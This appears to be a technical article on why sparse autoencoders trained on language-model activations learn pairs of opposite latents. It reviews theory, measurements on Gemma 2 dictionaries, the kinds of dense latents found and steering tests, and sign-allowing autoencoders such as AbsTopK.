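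In a cross, each token lies on one of two lines. If the two signed variables instead vary independently, many tokens are nonzero on both. Two antipodal pairs can still reconstruct every token, but a token at (3, 4) then has an L1 penalty of 7, compared with 5 if a latent pointed straight at it. If the number of latents were unlimited, the best dictionary would replace the two pairs with many latents pointing in all directions, up to one for each token.

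### ON and OFF cells in the retina

Neuroscientists met the same problem decades earlier, because a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative either. Ichinose and Habib (2022), in *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system*, describe how bipolar cells, the retina's second layer of neurons, split responses to contrast into an ON pathway for light and an OFF pathway for dark. In the simplest case, an ON cell fires more as a spot gets brighter relative to its surroundings, and an OFF cell fires more as the spot gets darker.

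A single cell could encode contrast by firing at an intermediate rate when contrast is zero and raising or lowering its rate from there, but it would fire more on average than a pair of cells. If contrast is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the single cell must add 1 to every value to keep its rate from going negative, so its average rate is 1. An ON cell and an OFF cell, each silent when contrast has the other's sign, have a combined average rate of 0.5. Choosing the single cell's baseline is the same calculation as setting an autoencoder's bias to the lowest value instead of the median.

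This reasoning belongs to efficient coding, the theory that sensory neurons transmit as much information as they can while using as few resources as possible. According to the review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), work from 2014 showed that a limit on the number of spikes explains why ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, split into ON and OFF types. *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles* predicts that the best mixture of the two types is not always half and half, but depends on the distribution of stimuli, the amount of noise and the measure of efficiency.

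The threshold also depends on the form of the cost. *Convex Efficient Coding* studies a nonnegative code for one variable I, with zero as its lowest value, under a penalty on squared activity instead of L1. One channel is best when

Prob(I = 0) > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²)

If a variable is zero on a share q of tokens and spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the rest, the right-hand side is ¾(1 − q) and the threshold is q = 3/7, or about 43%. Such a variable with zeros on 45% of tokens would have one channel under the squared penalty and two under L1. If the variable is always 0 or 1, the squared penalty gives a threshold of exactly one half. This is the highest threshold it can give, because the right-hand side can't exceed the share of nonzero values.

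The same paper simulates adding more and more zeros to the distribution. The OFF channel's range shrinks gradually and reaches zero at the threshold. The paper uses this result to explain why the retina, where activity is dense, splits variables into ON and OFF channels while the cortex, whose codes are sparser, does not.

In the retina, the two channels are separate cells that feed later stages of vision. The latents in an antipodal pair are part of the autoencoder, and the language model itself may represent the whole variable with a single direction.

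### Where the theorem stops

The result in the first of the three cases depends on the L1 penalty. Suppose the penalty counts active latents instead, and the reconstruction is exact. Every token whose value differs from the bias then activates at least one latent, however large the difference, so the best bias is the most common value, not the median. For the variable that is zero on 40% of tokens, the most common value is zero. Using one latent gives an average of 0.6 active latents per token, compared with 1.0 for the pair, so the best dictionary uses one latent. The results in the other two cases stay the same, because zero is both the median and the most common value in both.

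This matters because the pairs that Sun and colleagues studied come from JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, neither of which relies on L1. Dorrell's theorem makes such pairs unsurprising but does not predict them in detail. Pairs like the first case, where a one-sided variable splits only because the bias has moved off zero, are the hardest to justify without L1. The pair of rare latents is easier to justify because both penalties favour it.

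The theorem also assumes that using a second column has no drawback. In a trained dictionary of fixed width, that column could represent something else, so the size of the gain matters. At λ = 0.05, adding the second latent in the first case lowers the loss from 0.0266 to 0.0259, or about 3%. In the case with values −1, 0 and +1, it lowers the loss from 0.0216 to 0.0039, or about 82%. An autoencoder with too few columns could therefore reach a lower total loss by using one latent in the first case and two in the second, even though the theorem favors two in both.

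If the variables lie at right angles and each has its own pair, the penalty separates by axis, and each coordinate of the bias can be the median of its own variable. A real dictionary has far more directions than dimensions, so the bias cannot suit every variable at once, because a shift that helps one also moves the reference point of others. Dorrell shows that each latent's best activation then depends on the activations of the others, so the limits of a one-step encoder also apply again.

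One of his conditions does carry over to high-dimensional data. At any local optimum of the L1 loss, the cosine similarity between two columns limits how the latents' activations can be distributed. If the columns are exactly opposite, each latent's largest activation must be at least twice its average activation over all tokens. A latent that is either off or at one fixed strength meets this condition only if it is active on at most half of the tokens, the same threshold as before.

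Dorrell tested the general form of this condition on a sparse autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small and found no violations in 14 million ordered pairs of latents. But the test is easy to pass, because one token with a large enough activation can satisfy the condition.

At an optimum, the error along a latent's direction should average λ over the tokens where that latent is active. Dorrell tested this prediction as a more demanding check. He calculated from the training settings that λ was about 2.32 for a typical token, then measured the error for each latent. The median was 2.38, and 90% of latents were between 2.07 and 2.70. At least in this respect, an ordinary trained autoencoder comes close to the optimum the theory describes.

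## How often opposite pairs appear in trained dictionaries

The median rule gives the conditions under which a pair of opposite latents is the best choice, but not how many variables in a real language model meet them. Finding that number requires defining what counts as a pair and then searching trained dictionaries.

### The antipodality score

Sun and colleagues give every latent i a score:

sᵢ = max over all j ≠ i of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

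The score for latent i is the largest product of encoder cosine and decoder cosine between i and any other latent in the dictionary. If another latent's encoder and decoder directions are both nearly opposite to those of i, both cosines are near −1 and their product is near 1. No cosine exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a score above 0.9 means that both cosines are above 0.9 in absolute value.

| Encoder cosine | Decoder cosine | Product | What the two latents are |
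|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | −0.96 | 0.93 | An antipodal pair |
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Near-duplicates |
| −0.97 | −0.30 | 0.29 | Opposite detectors that write in unrelated directions |
| 0.02 | −0.96 | −0.02 | Unrelated detectors that write in opposite directions |

The second row shows a flaw in the score. Two latents that are almost copies of each other get the same 0.93 as a true pair, because the product of two positive numbers near 1 is also near 1. Sun and colleagues argue that a dictionary would gain nothing from keeping two copies. That argument is weak on its own, since under an L1 penalty several latents can share one direction without increasing the penalty. But they also found, for each latent, the encoder cosine and the decoder cosine that were largest in size, keeping the signs. Scores came close to 1 only where both cosines were close to −1, so near-duplicates do not explain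 the high scores in that dictionary. Requiring both cosines to be negative before multiplying would exclude near-duplicates in any dictionary.

A second limitation is that the score uses only weights, so it can be high even if one of the two latents never fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes such cases in two small dictionaries trained on artificial data, where the true directions are known. In one dictionary, latent 0 matches a true direction and fires whenever it should. Latent 5 matches the same direction with the sign reversed (absolute cosine 0.9998) and never fires. The paper counts five antipodal pairs across the two dictionaries, and every recovered latent that had no causal effect belongs to one of them. A search based on weights would report all five as pairs, although a latent that never fires represents nothing.

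In language models, at least, both latents in the frequent pairs seem to be in use. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reports that most latents active on more than 10% of tokens have an opposite partner that is also active on more than 10% of tokens, and that the two never fire together.

### What chance would produce

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d in d dimensions. Sun and colleagues did most of their work on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Its activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so the standard deviation is about 1/48, or 0.02.

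In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, each latent can be paired with 16,383 others. If their directions were random, the most negative cosine among those pairs would typically be about −0.08. The usual rough formula, √(2 ln N / d), where N is the number of latents and d is the dimension of their vectors, gives a slightly larger magnitude of 0.09. Across all 134 million pairs in the dictionary, the most negative cosine would be about −0.12. If each latent's encoder and decoder directions were the same, a typical score from chance alone would be below 0.01.

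Unlike random directions, learned latents may crowd into a small part of the space, because a language model's activations vary far more along some directions than others. This would make chance opposites more common. But a typical latent would have a partner at a cosine similarity of −0.95 by chance only if all 16,384 directions lay within about eight dimensions.

### What the measurements found

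Sun and colleagues studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2. In its JumpReLU dictionaries of 16,384 latents, they found that the antipodality score rises strongly with activation density. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, and this was clearest among those active on more than 30% of tokens.

The pattern occurs in more than one dictionary and with more than one activation function. Sun and colleagues also found it in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 16 and in two TopK dictionaries they trained, one on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and one on layer 11 of GPT-2. Both models are small by current standards, so these results are better evidence that the pattern holds across training methods than that it holds across model sizes.

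Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) had already reported in a workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, that dense latents typically come in nearly antipodal pairs. All three also worked on the later paper with Sun, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

Sun and colleagues don't report the total number of dense latents at layer 25, but it can be estimated from two of their percentages. They found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress next tokens beginning with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. A separate group, aligned with directions that barely affect the model's next-token prediction, made up 40%, and its size implies a total of about 125. So the dictionary has between about 100 and 130 dense latents out of 16,384, or less than 1%.

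Not all dense latents have partners. The letter latents in particular had a wide range of antipodality scores. Even if 120 dense latents formed 60 pairs, which is a generous assumption, letting activations go negative would save only 60 of the 16,384 columns by the formula Wieciech and colleagues use. The pairs would still be prominent in the code, with at least 12 of their latents active on an average token.

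Layer 25 is also not typical. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of dense latents is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, it fluctuates at the cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.1 but not at 0.2 or 0.3. Sun and colleagues attribute these fluctuations to variation in training, not to differences in what the layers represent.

These results don't include the share of all latents that have an opposite partner, and nobody appears to have published that figure for a language-model dictionary. Calculating it requires only the dictionary's two weight matrices and little computation, since 16,384 latents make 134 million pairs to compare. Google has since released autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), the weights are free to use, so anyone could calculate the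 share for much larger models than the ones in these studies.

### Do dense latents come from the language model or from training?

Dense latents might come from something in the language model's activations, or training might produce a few of them whatever the data. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the dense latents' directions from the activations and training a new dictionary on the result.

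They started with an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and took the subspace that its dense latents span, meaning every vector that can be built from their directions. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one that cover this subspace, then

x′ = x − VVᵀx

is the activation vector with everything in the subspace deleted. They trained a new autoencoder on the x′ vectors. For comparison, they trained another after deleting the subspace of an equal number of latents that were not dense. They did all of this at two widths, 16,384 and 32,768.

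After the dense subspace was deleted, the new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. Deleting the other subspace did not have this effect. These results suggest that dense latents depend on the data, since otherwise the new autoencoder should have learned replacements.

The comparison removes equal numbers of dense and rare latents, but the dense ones probably account for far more of the activations' variance, so removing them changes the data more. The main conclusion still holds, because variance is also a property of the activations. But the mismatch limits what can be learned from the experiment about the form of the dense signal. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse features, and deleting the subspace would delete those mixtures as well. The experiment also provides no evidence about pairing, because a one-sided quantity measured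 from a bias in the middle of its range would vanish just as a signed variable would.

The number of dense latents also levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps, so they are not a transient stage that longer training removes. However, a pair that lowers the loss should persist, so the plateau is equally consistent with the objective favouring pairs.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds that retraining with a different random start recovers much the same subspace but different individual latents. This can happen when two signed variables scatter the tokens evenly in all directions across a plane. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs then reconstruct the tokens equally well at any rotation, with the same average L1 penalty. One training run may put its pairs on the horizontal and vertical axes, and another may put them on the diagonals. In that case the plane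 is a property of the language model, but the choice of lines within it depends on the training run. A dense pair found in only one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that its particular line matters.

The same abstract reports that frequent latents are unusually similar in direction to the autoencoder's bias, and Sun and colleagues find a group of dense latents like this when they compare decoder directions with the bias at every layer. This is possibly because all tokens share a large common component but have different amounts of it. Tokens would then fall on both sides of the bias along its direction, even though the amount is always positive. The position of the bias would create the pair, as with the feature that runs from 0 to 10 with a bias at 6. This explanation is a guess, since the similarity alone doesn't establish the cause.

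### How training choices change the count

The number of dense latents depends partly on the thresholds. Suppose an opposite pair represents a variable that is normally distributed around the bias with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of θ = 0, each latent in the pair is active on 50% of tokens. At θ = 1 each is active on 16%. At θ = 1.5 each is active on about 7%, and neither counts as dense, although the pair still exists and points in the same directions. A stronger sparsity penalty can therefore lower the count of dense latents by raising the thresholds, without removing any pairs.

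Sparsity can also change the decoder directions. In toy models with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) measures the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder columns. This average is lowest when the number of active latents matches the true number of active features. With too many or too few active latents, latents mix several correlated features and the columns become less perpendicular. However, the average is not useful for finding antipodal pairs, because 60 perfectly opposite pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents would raise it by less than 0.000001.

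Sun and colleagues made the only direct comparison of dictionary widths, at layer 12, and also varied the sparsity. In every setting, a pair of latents lay along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and no setting produced significantly more latents along it. This fits the scalar theory, in which two latents are enough for one line however wide the dictionary is.

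Rajamanoharan and colleagues found under 80 dense latents among 131,000, which is also close to the 100 to 130 estimated here for a dictionary an eighth as wide. If the number of dense latents stays roughly constant, their share of the dictionary falls as the width grows. This comparison is loose because the two dictionaries differ in more than width.

Some researchers regard dense latents as a defect and try to train them away. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, and object that such penalties may remove real structure. The effect depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose, for example, that the loss adds the sum of the squared activation densities. An antipodal pair with densities of 40% and 40% adds 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Training could lower this penalty by splitting each latent into two that fire half as often, since four latents at 20% add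 only 0.16. It could also raise the activation thresholds, or stop representing the variable and leave it in the reconstruction error.

Raising the thresholds or dropping the variable could lower the count of dense latents without any change to the language model. In this example, splitting each side of the variable between two latents raises the count from two to four, because a latent active on 20% of tokens is still dense. The count would fall only if each side were split among five or more latents, so that each was active on less than 10% of tokens. Splitting would also fill the dictionary with the near-duplicates that distort the antipodality score.

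### The missing rare pairs

In theory, pairs can represent sparse variables as well as dense ones. In the earlier example with values −1, 0 and +1, the best dictionary uses a pair for a variable that is nonzero on only 4% of tokens. However, Sun and colleagues found high scores concentrated among dense latents.

This may be less of a conflict than it looks. Dense latents could have opposite partners at a higher rate and still make up a minority of pairs, because there are so few of them. If just 1% of the other 16,000 or so latents had an opposite partner, that would be 160 latents, more than all the dense ones in the layer 25 dictionary. Most pairs could therefore be non-dense even if score correlates with density.

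Still, if rare pairs really are rare, something has to explain it. Nobody seems to have tested the explanations, so they are inferences.

The simplest explanation is that language models have few rare signed variables. Specific topics, such as a landmark or a programming language, have no obvious negative amount. The quantities that do vary in both directions may mostly be dense ones, such as position in the text, which apply to nearly every token.

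A rare signed variable may also lack an opposite pair because one side is often much rarer than the other. Suppose the positive side occurs on 2% of tokens and the negative side on 0.01%, with values of +1 and −1. A latent for the negative side would then reduce the loss about 1/200 as much as one for the positive side. In a dictionary of fixed width, training will probably use the column that latent would need for something else, and a search for opposite pairs will find the positive latent without a partner.

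Wide dictionaries also tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones. In Dorrell's example, a latent for base64 text, which represents data as letters and digits, splits into separate latents for the letters and the digits. If this happens on both sides of a signed variable, no single latent points straight along the variable's line. If each narrow latent has a cosine of 0.7 with its own side of the line, and the remaining components are orthogonal to each other, two latents on opposite sides have a cosine of −0.49. Their score is about 0.24 if their encoder directions have the same cosine. This is far above chance, but a search for near-perfect pairs would miss them because the score is far below 0.9.

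The score may also be too low for pairs of rare latents. An encoder direction has to distinguish its latent from thousands of others, so it can tilt away from the decoder direction. If a pair's decoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.95 but its encoder directions only −0.5, the score falls to 0.48. Training noise makes this worse for the rarest latents, because a latent that is active on one token in a million has only about a thousand examples in a training run of a billion tokens.

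These explanations predict different scores. If rare signed variables are scarce, or their rarer side has no latent, rare latents should score near chance. If narrow latents have replaced the two sides, or the encoder directions have tilted, many rare latents should score between about 0.1 and 0.6. The distribution of scores among latents active on fewer than 1% of tokens, with encoder and decoder cosines listed separately, would do much to distinguish these explanations.

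## What the frequently active pairs in Gemma 2 encode

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test and a cut-off for each. The classes concern position in the text, the entropy of the model's output, the main direction of variance, word type, the current topic and the first letter of the next token.

A pair could pass any of these tests without representing a signed variable. If it does represent one, the same quantity should keep increasing from the far end of one latent's range, through the bias, to the far end of the other's. The language model should also use the two sides as lower and higher values of that quantity. Position and entropy pairs come closest to meeting these conditions, although in both cases the quantity may never be negative inside the model.

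### Position in the text

Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and projected the activations onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between this projection and the token's distance from each of the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. This correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it is 1 if the projection always rises with distance, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no such trend. They counted a latent as tracking position if at least one of the three correlations exceeded 0.4 in absolute value.

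Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track distance from the start of the input appear throughout the model. At layer 5, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. Latent 8680 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Its pattern did not change when Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks, for which distance from a newline is only a proxy.

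They measured the projection instead of the latent's activation because they suspected that the direction encodes position even where the latent is off. The projection is useful for studying a pair because it covers both latents' sides of the line. However, two exactly opposite latents always have equal and opposite correlations, so the second latent's score does not confirm the first's.

A distance is never negative, so the autoencoder may use two latents for it only because its bias lies partway along the range. The rank correlation can't detect this, because adding a constant to every projection doesn't change their order.

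The correlation also does not show that the projection changes steadily. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens, and a feature is on for the first four and off for the rest, apart from small random noise. Its rank correlation with distance would be about −0.48, enough to pass the test, although the feature only marks the start of a sentence. A plot of the average projection at each distance would show whether a latent changes gradually or in a single step.

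### Entropy of the output

After the last layer, the model rescales the activation vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector's components along some directions barely change the scores directly, yet they account for a substantial part of its length. In their workshop paper, Stolfo and colleagues reported that some dense latents reconstruct a subspace of this matrix that earlier work had linked to the model's internal computation.

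For the dictionary at layer 25, Sun and colleagues measured the fraction of each encoder direction's length that lies in the ten directions the matrix amplifies least. They called a latent nullspace-aligned if this fraction was above 0.2. Only about 65 latents (0.4%) pass, and three quarters of those are dense. The cut-off is well above the score of about 0.07 expected for a random direction, but it is still loose, because a latent that scores 0.2 has only 4% of its encoder direction's squared length in those ten directions.

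These latents are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, so Sun and colleagues intervened on the model. For one latent from each antipodal pair with a score above 0.3, they replaced the activation's component along the decoder direction with the bias's component and measured the change in output entropy over 10,000 tokens of web text. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. Intervening on some of these latents changed entropy much more than intervening on 50 randomly chosen latents. Latent 14325, which is paired with latent 13748, had by far the largest effect. Removing the pair's direction lowered entropy, and the pair's combined activation correlates strongly with entropy across tokens.

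A direction that the output matrix maps to zero can still affect entropy through RMSNorm, which rescales the vector by dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the part of the vector that the matrix uses has length 3 and the part it maps to zero has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so after division the used part has length 0.6. If the other part drops to zero, the used part has length 1 after division, and every score difference grows by the same factor. If two candidate tokens differ in score by twice the length of the used part, the more likely token's probability rises from 77% to 88%, and entropy falls.

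To check this mechanism, Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the scaling factor frozen at its original value, and the entropy change shrank substantially. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, and it is more direct evidence than a correlation with position.

An effect on entropy through the length of the vector is weaker evidence for a signed variable, because the length depends on the square of the ignored component. A component of −4 lengthens the vector as much as a component of +4. If the variable ran from −4 to +4, entropy would be highest at both ends and lowest in the middle, and the variable's sign would not affect entropy this way. For entropy to rise steadily along the line, the component would have to stay on one side of the model's own zero, perhaps between 2 and 6 with the bias at 4. The two latents would then represent more and less than the usual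 amount of something that is always present.

Sun and colleagues do not specify how they combined the two activations. If they subtracted one from the other, the correlation favours the always-positive component, but if they added them, it favours the variable whose sign is irrelevant.

Other nullspace-aligned latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them track attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever their content.

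### The first principal component

In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, one antipodal pair consistently lies close to the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. More than 56% of each latent's squared length therefore lies along that component. Other dense latents have little of their length even in the top five components combined.

Of the classes with a clear pair, this one gives the weakest support for a signed variable. Principal components measure variation around the mean, so the data always lie on both sides of the mean. Any quantity with a large variance could produce the pair if the bias is near the middle of its values. Sun and colleagues couldn't identify what the pair represents, so there is no way to check whether its two sides are opposites.

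### Content words and function words

Many dense latents in the early layers depend on the type of word. Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts tagged by part of speech. Single categories such as "verb" predicted the latents poorly, so the researchers grouped nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs together as "meaningful words".

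The prediction was scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Because both the prediction and the outcome are yes-or-no, the AUC is the average of the share of activating tokens that are meaningful words and the share of non-activating tokens that are not. Many early dense latents score about 0.8, which could mean that both shares are 80%.

In one pair at layer 2, latent 15089 fires on words that carry a lot of meaning, and latent 13092 fires on function words such as "the" and "in". The split only partly matches the distinction between content and grammar, because 13092 also fires on proper nouns, which count as meaningful words in the test. If the pair formed a single axis for how much meaning a word carries, names and articles would have to be at the same end.

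Two mutually exclusive features explain the pair at least as well as a signed variable does. A word normally has one part of speech in a sentence, so the model could represent different groups of words in opposite directions without confusing them. The AUC can't rule this out because it uses only whether a latent is active, not how strongly. These latents also make up most of those that cause the unstable counts of dense latents in layers 0 to 4.

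### Context-binding pairs

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long stretches of text, and their activity is unrelated to position. Sun and colleagues call them context-binding latents. Each one seems to have a clear topic within one text but a different topic in another.

Latent 7541 at layer 12 is the paper's main example. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, was asked to explain the latent from five passages that activate it. Its explanations were specific when the passages came from one text, naming the band Greta Van Fleet in one case and the *Beautiful Creatures* book series in another. When the passages came from different texts, the explanations were vague, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

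The partner latent usually takes over when the main topic or entity changes. Sun and colleagues show two texts for each of three pairs:

| Pair | Text | First latent is active on | Second latent is active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7541 and 2009, layer 12 | A | Facts about a casino | The search for a buyer |
| | B | Healthcare | A press conference |
| 15275 and 11449, layer 13 | A | Children's mental health | Mentions of the podcast |
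| | B | Promotions at Dave & Buster's, an arcade and restaurant chain | Financial measures |
| 14906 and 14599, layer 12 | A | Descriptions of a game | The teams, and who won or lost |
| | B | Text or numbers about sunrise | Years or locations |

#### The steering experiment

To find out whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues moved the activations along the pair's line and examined the continuations:

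1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, ending just after a newline.
2. They collected the phrases of at least five consecutive tokens on which each latent was active in that text.
3. The model continued the text without steering, and Gemini judged whether the continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.
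4. The model continued the text again, once with steering toward each latent. At the last token, they removed whatever the activation contained along the pair's directions, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in that text. Gemini judged these continuations in the same way.

Removing the old component first matters because the two latents lie on the same line. If the activation extended 5 units toward the second latent, adding 4 toward the first would still leave it on the second latent's side.

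When Sun and colleagues steered toward latent 7541 in the casino text, the model wrote about who owned the casino. Steering toward 2009 produced a passage about a company seeking a buyer. In the other text, steering toward 7541 produced a passage about food and health aid for Syrian refugees, and steering toward 2009 produced one that quoted the US ambassador. The same directions were added in both texts, so the specific content had to come from the text the model had already read.

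The unsteered continuation may already favour one of the two topics, so Sun and colleagues counted flips, the cases in which steering changed the judgement. A pair's score is the fraction of its flips that went in the intended direction. The pair at layer 13 in the table scored 81.5%, and the pair 14906 and 14599 scored 76.5%. If the direction of steering made no difference, about half the flips would go in the intended direction. They scored only pairs with at least 40 flips and set the cut-off for the class at 75%, which for 40 flips is about three standard errors above one half.

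The flip rate leaves out every case in which steering changed nothing. If 40 of 50 flips are correct, the rate is 80% whether the experiment used 100 prompts or 1,000. A high rate therefore shows that flips usually go in the right direction, but not that steering usually causes one. Steering at twice the earlier activation may also have effects that ordinary activations do not.

#### What the "unclear" judgements show

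Sun and colleagues then had Gemini compare the continuations with phrases from other texts. For the 11 pairs with the highest flip scores, at layers 12 to 17, the share of "unclear" judgements ranged from 2.4% to 5.1% with phrases from the same text, averaging about 4%. With phrases from other texts, it ranged from 53.1% to 79.8%, averaging about 69%.

One interpretation is that the pair's line acts as a kind of register that marks which of the topics in the current text is active. Neither end would then have a fixed meaning. One end might stand for a casino in one text and healthcare in the next, and the model would have to infer from each text which topic each end represents.

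The contrast in "unclear" judgements is weaker support for this than it looks. A continuation resembles the text it continues, so phrases from that text are easier to match regardless of what the latents represent. A useful control would be to steer an ordinary latent with a fixed topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the same way. Phrases about the bridge from other texts should still match, and the share of unclear judgements should stay low. Sun and colleagues report no such control. The flips are better evidence, because the resemblance between a text and its continuation favours neither latent.

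It is harder to exclude the possibility that each latent in a pair has a fixed but abstract meaning. In both texts for the first pair, latent 7541 is active on background subject matter and latent 2009 on current developments. An axis from background to news would also explain the steered continuations. Two texts are too few to support this guess, and the vague explanations of 7541 across texts do not point to any single theme. The guess could be tested by writing a description from one set of texts and checking whether it predicts which latent is active in new ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a general feature that is hard to interpret.

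#### A sign without a fixed meaning

If the register interpretation is right, the pair only partly fits the definition of a signed variable. The model uses both sides of the line, and moving from one to the other changes the topic. But a larger value on one side need not mean less of what the other side represents. For example, "casino facts" is not the negative of "looking for a buyer".

The model could use such a sign even if neither side has a fixed meaning. Attention, which moves information between tokens, weights an earlier token by the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from the earlier token. If the line contributes to both vectors in the same way, it adds to the product when the two tokens are on the same side and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. Reversing every sign in the text would leave these products unchanged, so the sign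 would only need to be consistent within one text. This mechanism is speculative. Sun and colleagues suggest that future work study the circuits that use these directions.

The 11 pairs may also represent fewer than 11 variables. The subspace spanned by latents active on more than 20% of tokens changes little between layers 10 and 22, so the three pairs at each of layers 12, 13 and 14 could lie along the same few lines, learned separately by each layer's autoencoder.

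*The Residual Stream Has a Geometry of Time*, a preliminary forum write-up, offers some indirect support. It reports that information persisting across many tokens is concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace, which could include a representation of the current topic. It does not show that the subspace contains signed axes.

### Letters of the next token

Sun and colleagues call the letter latents "alphabet latents". To find them, they multiplied each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and selected a latent if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or of the 100 it suppresses most, share a first character. At layer 25, 114 latents meet this criterion, and most of them are not dense. Latent 15287, for R, is active on 16% of tokens, while a narrower latent for "br" is active on 0.6%.

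Latents that promote tokens with a particular first letter can be dense without being paired. A letter has no natural opposite, so a single latent can be enough to raise the scores of all tokens that begin with R.

### Unexplained and mixed latents

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures, as Sun and colleagues suspect. The analysis relies mainly on one small model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer, so larger models may contain other classes.

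A latent that passes a test may still not align with an axis the model uses. Suppose a layer represents distance within the sentence on one axis and distance within the paragraph on a perpendicular one, and the two vary independently by equal amounts. A pair along the diagonal would have a correlation of about 0.7 with each distance and would pass both tests. Sun and colleagues found latents that correlate with both distances. This is partly because full stops and newlines occur together in text, but the researchers also suspect that some latents combine the two distances. Retraining recovers much the same dense subspace but not the same latents, which makes it more likely that some latents are mixtures.

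*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* supports the idea of a shared subspace with a different method. It adds a small linear channel beside the autoencoder, which can carry dense signals without a sparsity constraint. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a 24-dimensional channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The channel needs no opposite pairs, but it also has no preferred axes, because rotating its internal coordinates leaves the output unchanged. This result therefore suggests that the dense signals occupy few dimensions, but it doesn't identify the individual variables.

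### Which pairs support a signed variable

Position pairs are the strongest candidates for encoding a single graded quantity, because their projections correlate with a measurable distance on both sides of the bias. The evidence that the model uses the line a pair's latents span is strongest for the entropy pair. In both cases, the pair may encode a nonnegative amount, with the bias in the middle of its range, so the evidence supports a single variable more strongly than it supports a variable with truly negative values.

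Steering with context-binding pairs works in both directions, but the two latents in a pair appear to represent topics rather than amounts, and those topics change from text to text. A researcher who labelled one of these latents from its strongest activations across many texts would probably get a label that is wrong for most of those texts.

Word-type pairs look more like mutually exclusive categories than ends of a scale, and the principal-component pair is unexplained. The forum post *Empirical Insights into Feature Geometry in Sparse Autoencoders* found that opposite directions in Gemma Scope dictionaries usually have unrelated meanings, and that concepts with opposite meanings do not point in opposite directions. Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" are therefore a poor model for what most of these pairs encode.

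## Autoencoders that allow negative activations

If antipodal pairs arise because activations can't be negative, an autoencoder that allows negative activations should need only one latent per line. Researchers have built at least two such autoencoders for language models. Zhu and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing which latents stay active. Wieciech and colleagues also changed the activation function and the loss.

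### AbsTopK

AbsTopK keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Among vectors with at most k nonzero entries, the result is the closest to the pre-activations u. Setting an entry to zero adds its square to the squared distance, so the best choice is to keep the entries with the largest squares. TopK solves the same problem with the added condition that activations be nonnegative.

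With k = 2, the four pre-activations from the earlier example give:

| Pre-activation | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Squared distance from u | 4.16 | 1.60 |

TopK would match this result if its dictionary had a fifth latent pointing opposite to the third, so AbsTopK needs one fewer column but does not represent anything that TopK cannot.

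Zhu and colleagues tested their "man" and "woman" latent on generated pairs of sentences that differ only in which of the two words they use. They chose this one latent as an illustration, so the test doesn't show how many latents behave this way.

### Results on four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two middle layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Every dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. They set k to about a tenth of the number of entries, so k was 51 for Pythia-70M and 256 for Qwen3-4B. The larger models' codes are therefore less sparse than usual.

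AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels tested. The comparison with JumpReLU is weaker because JumpReLU's threshold was adjusted by hand to vary its sparsity.

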